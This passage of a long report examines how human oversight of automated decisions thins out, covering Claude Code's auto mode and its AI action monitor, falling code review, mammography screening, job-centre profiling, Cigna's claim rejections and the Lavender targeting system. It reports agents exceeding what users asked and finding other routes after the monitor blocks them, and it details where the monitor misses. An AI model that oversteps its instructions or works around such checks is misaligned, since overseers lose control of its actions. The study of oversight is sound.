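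One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This suggests that people will adapt more slowly, not that they won't adapt at all. There is some evidence that people who use agents a lot supervise them differently.

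### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

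Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. If more automatic approval meant that people had stopped supervising, interruptions would probably have fallen. On Anthropic's interpretation, a supervisor needs to be able to intervene when it matters, which fits the theories of human control that don't require constant attention.

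Other explanations also fit the numbers. A user who has turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so her interruptions could rise even if she objects less often overall. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

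Not every interruption catches a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to go on alone in 7%. The study doesn't measure how many errors users missed, so it can't show whether interrupting works better than approving each action.

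The figures look more like a change of method than neglect. The new method suits mistakes that develop over several minutes, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, because someone who glances at the screen can still stop the agent. It does little against a command that deletes a database in a second. Such actions seem to be uncommon. In a separate sample of individual actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

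The agent can also stop by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This can help a person who isn't watching, although Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

### Automated approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and API users still had to turn it on. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

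Auto mode lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits in the project's history. Another AI model checks the rest, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it checks the action again more carefully.

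Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full check blocked 0.4%. But the full check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick decision. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

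In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" may want tidier code, but she hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Users of auto mode have to word their instructions carefully because those instructions also serve as permission.

The check also produces more false alarms than real ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the check blocks about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones at these rates. The user rarely has to deal with these blocks, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval. She may then have to judge an unusual situation after hours without a prompt, which is the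 problem Bainbridge described.

The default also affects who is responsible for a bad approval. A developer who turns on auto mode has decided to rely on it, and a bad approval can be traced to that decision. For a developer who never opens the settings, Anthropic has made the decision, so the company seems to bear more of the responsibility.

Some users keep certain decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects accounts from Anthropic's customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but he checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, a business software company, checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic picked these customers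 to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. Still, reading a few important requests carefully seems a better use of attention than clicking through hundreds.

Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the code is good. When the online shop's agent wrote code that compared the expiry date with the date in London, it was editing a file inside the project, so auto mode would have allowed the edit without reviewing it. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, but either way someone has to review the code.

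## What happens to code review when output doubles

At many software companies, a developer can't merge a change until a colleague has reviewed it. The colleague looks for defects, but review has two other purposes. Developers learn how the code works by reading each other's changes, and an approval records that a second person agreed to the merge and can answer for it.

Reviewers may be worse at finding defects than people assume. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites two studies at Microsoft. In one, most comments were style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent. The other concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic, and are useful mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking participation in review to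 better software, though this may be because careful teams both take part in review more and write better software.

An approval shows who is responsible only if the record matches what happened. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech start-up where an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a figure that would otherwise pass as valid was fixed. The platform recorded the approvals without the condition, and both changes were merged through the team's lead account without the fix. Agent sessions had also used that account to submit 88 reviews of the engineers' pull requests, so a name on a review doesn't always mean that a person did the review.

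### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use. The researchers obtained company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

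He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using an AI tool. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% rise, while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1). Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already producing far more before they started using AI.

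Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, because people start using AI at different times. It assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have changed as their colleagues' did. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption, but the estimated effect of AI would still include the extra output of someone who began working harder in the same month.

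The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Little changed on the date of the announcement. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised it by about 50% by the end. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest aren't statistically significant at the usual level.

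The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces is unlikely to explain how developers met the target. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in output. These checks don't measure whether the extra code was worth having.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

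These percentages make it look as though reviewers did less. If the earlier volume is scaled to 100 pull requests, and the shares and the growth have roughly the same starting point, the totals are:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals they gave without comment roughly doubled. The number of changes that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold.

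A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it carefully. She may have found nothing wrong, or a bot may already have listed the problems. But she now has twice as many changes to review, and they are longer.

Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection.

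At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests waited 66 hours or more, and that figure later fell. For those with a commented human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more changes bypassed this kind of careful review, some through an automatic approval system that the company introduced late in the study.

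### Why flat reverts prove little

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly when reviewers commented less. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8. If reviewers had been catching many serious errors, one might expect more changes to go wrong once they commented less.

He and colleagues also checked whether AI-labelled changes were followed by more repairs. In the week after merging one, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But the developer was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so that pattern probably reflects a busy developer more than a faulty change. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, faster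 than any other type of work. The researchers had no access to the issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

The revert rate might barely change even if review catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious error, a review with a comment catches half of these, and nothing else catches any. When 39% of changes get such a review, about 4.0 errors escape per 100 changes, and when 21% do, about 4.5 escape. If one escaped error in ten leads to a prompt revert, the revert rate rises from 0.40% to 0.45%, which would be easy to miss. But because volume has tripled, the total number of escaped errors over the same period rises from 4 to about 14.

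He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. There are at least three possible explanations. First, human review may have been largely redundant, as the Microsoft studies suggest, so losing some of it did little harm. Second, automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Their coverage rose at the right time, but the study doesn't record what they found or missed. Third, the harm may be slow or of a kind that reverts don't reveal, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

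A company could test whether it still needs human review by merging a random selection of low-risk changes without it. It would also switch off the automated reviewer for half of those changes and half of the low-risk changes that people still review, then trace later incidents to the changes that caused them. If human review was redundant all along, removing it should make no difference, whether the bots are on or off. If bots have replaced it, removing it should do harm only where the bots are off. A slow loss of understanding is harder to detect, because a developer who learns the code from one reviewed change can use that knowledge on an unreviewed one. To measure that loss, the company would have to give whole teams different review rules for about a year, then compare how long each team takes to find the cause of a failure.

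### Open-source AI projects

A company with a public target and no limit on AI spending is not typical. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured review in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

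The rate held at around 80% for changes with no detected use of AI and was typically about eight points lower for AI-written changes. In June 2026, for instance, it was 79% for the former and 71% for the latter. But weighting each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests removes the gap, with both rates at 78%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two people in one repository merge 900 AI-written changes, 60% of them reviewed, and 20 people in another merge 100, 90% of them reviewed. Pooling all the changes gives a review rate of 63%, but weighting by contributors gives 87%. The pooled figure is the better guide to how much unreviewed code is entering these projects, while the weighted figure better reflects review habits in a typical contributor's project. By the weighted measure, people review AI-written changes about as often as other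 changes.

Review rates fell mainly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts fleet operators, meaning accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. They selected the accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether AI wrote the changes, so some may run ordinary scripts. The share of these accounts' changes that were reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30% in February 2026 and 20% by June. New repositories account for much of the fall. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, the June rate was 44%.

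Across all three groups, the review rate fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. The later figure matches the company's, but the cause is different because much of the open-source decline comes from the growing share of fleet accounts. In the 332 continuously active repositories, the overall rate rose slightly, from about 76% to 78%. More AI-written code evidently doesn't have to mean less review, at least when AI's detectable share of submitted changes is only about a sixth.

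Reviewers may still be looking less closely. Human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half in changes without detected AI use, and slightly further in AI-written ones. Most of that drop came from changes getting longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. AI-written changes also drew about 1.1 comments each.

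Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in another collection of public projects, where the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. For 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

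### Defects and incidents elsewhere

Other revert data also give little cause for alarm. *Not All Agents Are Equal* followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted changes by the coding agent Codex about half as often as changes by humans, and changes by Devin, another agent, about 1.3 times as often. The differences between the other three agents and humans could be due to chance.

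AI-written code can cause problems that don't lead to a revert. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found a consistently lower revert rate for AI-generated code than for human code over twelve months, but more build failures before release. Once in use, functions written mostly by AI had their median computing power use rise to about 1.31 times the starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions. The difference is modest, but a count of reverts doesn't capture it.

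Security flaws can also remain until someone exploits them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked 182 repositories and found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses and more vulnerable dependencies than human ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were signs of poor structure that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were rarer but often severe. Larger fixes had more problems, and fix size explained most of the apparent difference between agents.

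The most worrying numbers come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that Faros tracked 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier rate, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. If that is typical, the fact that reverts stayed flat at one company is not very reassuring. But Faros profits when managers worry about such things, and teams that adopt AI quickly may be changing a lot else at the same time. Its figures are a good reason to look at incidents directly, which He and colleagues couldn't do, but they are weaker evidence of how large the harm is.

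Studies of what happens to agents' code after merging can also disagree because they measure it differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) says in its subtitle that measurement choices "decide the verdict".

### Whether people should stop reading every line

Some developers have concluded that they should stop reviewing code line by line. Monperrus makes the academic case, arguing that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply and that requiring people to review the code agents write is a dead end. He says reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass, which gives an illusion of assurance, and the queue grows as fast as the agents write. He would have an independent agent check each routine change and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

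In *How to Kill the Code Review*, an essay published by Latent.Space, Jain (2026) writes that people couldn't keep up with code review even when humans wrote all the code, and that software teams managed without line-by-line review for decades. Jain proposes that people review specifications and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line changes.

In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes making it a rule not to read any of the code. For a service that reports live football scores, he would write down what users need, have an agent write tests for it, let several models review the code, and then try to break the finished product himself. He admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that he accepts more faults in exchange for speed. He also says that people used review to learn the codebase and keep track of each other's work, and that teams will have to deliberately find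 other ways to do both.

The online shop's discount codes would be a hard case for Martin's method. Unless his requirement named a time zone, every model could default to London time, and he would have to think to test a code from Los Angeles to catch the error. He concedes that different models can make the same mistake when the specification is wrong. But a colleague in London might also have read the faulty line without noticing the problem, so the example doesn't show that reading the code would have been better.

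Monperrus doesn't report a new experiment, and some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He relies partly on agents' success on SWE-bench, but earlier studies found that some fixes that pass its tests are still wrong. He suggests requiring several reviewing agents to agree, but their agreement adds less assurance if they tend to make the same mistakes. His case also depends heavily on how accurate AI reviewers are, which is a separate question.

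Defenders of human review often accept that people do it badly. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, says reviewers are at "a severe disadvantage" with AI-written code. Monperrus starts from a similar premise, but Spinellis concludes that reviewers should be more vigilant. That advice is unlikely to help a reviewer whose workload has just doubled. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, instead asks developers to submit evidence that their changes work, such as tests and manual checks, so that reviewers can concentrate on risk, intent and accountability.

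The stronger reply is that review helps a team share knowledge. In a blog post, ezyang (2025) argues that review should help the team maintain a shared vision of what the system should do, because language models have to rediscover the system every time they run. Glyph's *What Is Code Review For?* likewise calls review a social process. A colleague can learn from a mistake that a reviewer points out, but a model forgets it once the conversation is over. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations for the team with each merge. These might well be clearer than a busy colleague's comments, but someone would still have to read them.

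Agarwal and colleagues draw on practitioners' blog posts and online discussions to describe how the loss could build up. In their theory, developers who skim don't learn how the code works, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change, so they skim more. They haven't tested it. If it is right, the damage would appear slowly, and a team might notice only when something broke and nobody knew where to look.

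The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hardly anyone thinks people should read every routine change closely, and Monperrus would still have people review the dangerous ones. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, a follow-up to the argument for ending review, says the shift is "not from review to nothing". The two sides still disagree about whether a team that has stopped reading its ordinary code can tell which changes are dangerous. A two-line fix to a date comparison would probably count as routine under any of these proposals, but only someone who knows that the shop has customers in California would recognise the danger in it.

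## Quick checking of automated decisions outside software

Swedish researchers have tested a milder form of what Monperrus proposes for code. A computer sorted breast scans into routine and risky ones, and radiologists gave the risky ones a second reading. Job centres, insurers and armies also have people check automated decisions, sometimes in seconds, but there is much less evidence about what happens to the errors in those settings.

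### One radiologist or two

Screening programmes traditionally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), but radiologists with this training are in short supply, according to Lund University. In the MASAI trial, half of the women got this double reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans that scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

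Radiologists therefore still read every scan, and they had no AI verdict to override. The AI score determined only how many radiologists read each scan. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports a 44% reduction in reading work. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly one woman in eight still had a second reader.

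Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers, but that alone doesn't make the method safe, because a programme can find more harmless tumours and still miss dangerous ones. The better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports these for almost 106,000 women who entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022.

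| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before seeing the results, the researchers set the largest acceptable increase in interval cancers at 20%, a kind of threshold that the theories of human control leave unspecified. The observed rate was 12% lower with the new method, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. The trial doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers, and it can't rule out an increase of about 0.3 per 1,000 women.

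This trial is the strongest evidence in any field covered here that people can safely check less, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. It removed most second readings and also gave the remaining radiologists marks to guide them, so the lost readings may have done some harm that the marks more than offset. Nobody asked the radiologists to read faster, so the trial provides little evidence about reviewers who skim.

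It also applies to a particular version of the software. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. In the comparison of model versions mentioned above, the older version, also numbered 1.7, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, about 13% of those cancers would have had only one reader with the older version, and 6.5% with the newer one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. The update seems to have helped, but a hospital would have to check each new version, and companies replace coding models far more often.

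### Losing the skill to check

The trial also leaves open what happens to radiologists who read with AI support for ten years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, describes an irony that gives reason for concern. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

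Bainbridge explained how operators lose the skill they need to take over from automation. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand become clumsier at it. They can quickly recall only the knowledge they use often, and they learn which strategies work only by trying them and seeing the result. Operators who once ran the plant by hand can rely on that experience for a while, but their replacements never had it.

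Bainbridge also saw a problem with monitoring. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person can, the person can't follow the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice, although a manager looking at the budget is likely to conclude the opposite.

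Medical researchers have begun to test the first part of her argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen as they look. Before four Polish centres introduced AI, experienced doctors there found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the centres introduced it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

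The fall is large, but Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, the doctors would look less skilled than they were.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

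| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors found significantly more growths with AI, and neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. A fall as steep as the Polish one would mean an odds ratio of about 0.73. The experienced Norwegian doctors had a ratio of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. Learning could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors, since more than a year passed between the two phases.

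Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when tested, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may come from a habit, perhaps of moving the eyes less while waiting for the computer to mark something, and it may fade once the AI is gone.

That would be good news for a doctor whose system breaks down for a month, but less so for a supervisor, who has to notice what the system misses while using it every day. The Polish study comes closer to her situation. Neither study measured whether doctors caught fewer of the AI system's misses. The MASAI radiologists still read every scan, so they kept more of their practice than Bainbridge's operators did, and much more than a developer who stops reading code.

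### Five minutes at a Polish job centre

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Most people were placed in profile two, which gave access to the widest range of help. About a third were placed in profile three, for people judged to have the lowest "employment potential", and most of them were offered nothing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how the centres' counsellors used the software.

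The software took eight answers from existing records. A counsellor asked 16 more questions, chose each answer from a fixed list, and then either accepted the computed profile or changed it. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, an interview took 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews were over within four minutes.

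Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Even if every change had moved somebody out of the third profile, this would have helped fewer than 2% of the people the software placed there. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how and were willing to do it occasionally.

There are good reasons to doubt that the software was nearly always right, as it would have to be to justify such a low rate of changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the software failed basic methodological standards. The data about people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.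 Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile.

In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, so automation bias is a poor explanation for the 0.58%. Disagreeing took more work and carried more risk than agreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked time, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

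The figure also leaves out much of what counsellors decided. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. Choices like these affected the result without appearing as overrides, and they didn't always help the person.

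Few of the people affected could have spotted an error. Some didn't know that a counsellor was profiling them or which profile they had received, and there was no appeal procedure. The ministry refused several times to release the questions and scoring, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, eventually obtained them after a court case. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system because parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. The government then planned to abolish it by December 2019. Critics stopped the system five years after it started, partly on a point unrelated to whether the profiles were right.

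### A second per claim at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent far less time on each case than the Polish counsellors. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that the company's doctors had used a system called PXDX to reject more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

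PXDX is a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, so it needs no sophisticated AI. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software flags it, and a company doctor signs the rejection. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that the doctors signed rejections in batches and never opened the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 rejections took about ten seconds.

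One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken her about 10,000 hours. It isn't known how often doctors refused to sign, though former doctors said the counts in the company's spreadsheet were all rejections.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not prevent care. In a follow-up by ProPublica, the company added that it doesn't use PXDX for all claims and had passed any savings on to its clients. That limit was already in the first article, and Cigna provided no evidence about the savings. The Hospitalist reports that members have since sued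 the company, alleging that it failed to review their claims thoroughly.

The 1.2-second figure comes from Cigna's own records, which are better evidence than memory. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The account of what happened during that time comes from former employees, most of them unnamed, and Cigna disputes it.

Nobody outside the company knows how many of the rejections were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, 300,000 rejections would lead to 15,000 appeals, which would give no information about the other 285,000. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed over a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled for the patient seven months after the test.

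The chair of a congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans won about 80% of their appeals against refusals to approve a procedure. Those refusals come from a different process than PXDX, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure isn't an error rate. Still, it suggests that a low number of appeals doesn't prove the rejections were right.

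Cigna's reasoning resembles the earlier cost calculation, except that a missed error can save the company money. Rejecting a claim after an ordinary review can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these claims were worth, so checking them properly wasn't worth the expense. For years Cigna had paid such claims without reading them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A company that finds checking too expensive can either pay or refuse claims without reading them. If it wrongly refuses one, it saves the price of the claim, and the error costs it nothing unless the patient appeals.

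### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account, citing unnamed intelligence officers, of how the Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp", although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

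Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, and at one point as many as 37,000 people were on its list. Fortune (2024) passed on these claims with the warning that it could not verify them. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and the Lieber Institute likewise writes of thousands of civilians whom the system may have misidentified. (Being on the list isn't the same as being attacked.)

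The check the officers describe could catch few of these mistakes. It would reveal when the system had marked a woman, but it would pass every man, including those with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. At 20 seconds per person, one officer would need about 206 hours to check the whole list. More thorough checks would have required many more officers or a shorter list. An intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

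The army denies nearly all of this. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. The army says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians for each target.

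The army's and the officers' accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but they could both be right about the checking, since the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The army's reply gives no average time per target, and neither side has said how often officers rejected a marked person. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

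The 20-second figure is weaker evidence than Cigna's 1.2 seconds because it is one unnamed officer's estimate of his own habit, and nobody has published a record to check it against. If it is even roughly true, though, the approvals were close to the button-pressing that critics in the weapons debate had in mind when they asked for meaningful human control.

### Why the cases turned out differently

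The four cases of reduced checking can be compared on four points. The entries for Lavender depend on the officers' disputed accounts.

| | Do errors come to light? | Who bears them? | Can the checker disagree? | Did anyone test the reduced checking first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography (MASAI) | Often, within about two years | The woman | Yes | Yes, in a randomised trial |
| Polish job centres | Rarely | The unemployed person | Yes, with a written reason on record | No known test |
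| Cigna's PXDX | Mostly if the patient appeals | The patient | Unclear | No known test |
| Lavender | Rarely, and too late | The person attacked and anyone nearby | Reportedly, but under pressure to approve | Reportedly only the system's accuracy |

In every case, errors mainly harm someone other than the checker, so this can't explain why mammography did better. The cases differ in whether anyone counts the errors. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, and the Swedish researchers then added it to the total for the woman's study group. A Polish job seeker who never got on a training course can't know whether it would have led to a job. A patient whose claim is wrongly rejected knows she has to pay, but usually doesn't know that the insurer made a mistake.

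People who can override a system may still not be free to disagree with it. The Polish software let counsellors override its decisions, but they rarely did. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that "they were always pressuring us" to provide more targets. Sterz and colleagues would ask whether these people had causal power or only a pseudo-option. The override rate alone can't answer that question. The Polish rate is informative only because there is separate evidence that the tool was poor and that many of its users thought so.

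According to Ynetnews, the officers said that the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's results, put its accuracy at 90%, and then approved it for wide use. At that rate, one result in ten is wrong, which is a reason to check carefully, and the sample could not show whether 20 seconds would be enough to find the errors. Cigna's preparations had a similar gap. A former official said that the company's lawyers had approved the idea, and managers had estimated the savings, but neither step would show how many rejections were mistaken.

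The MASAI researchers tested the software and the radiologists together, on ordinary patients, against the arrangement they wanted to replace. Most software companies have not run a test like this. The company that set out to double its output let human review decline, and there is no sign that it first compared the lower level of review with the earlier one. It merged thousands of changes a month, so it could have run that comparison much faster than the Swedish researchers, who had to wait two years to see which cancers they had missed.

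## Ways to get more from limited checking time

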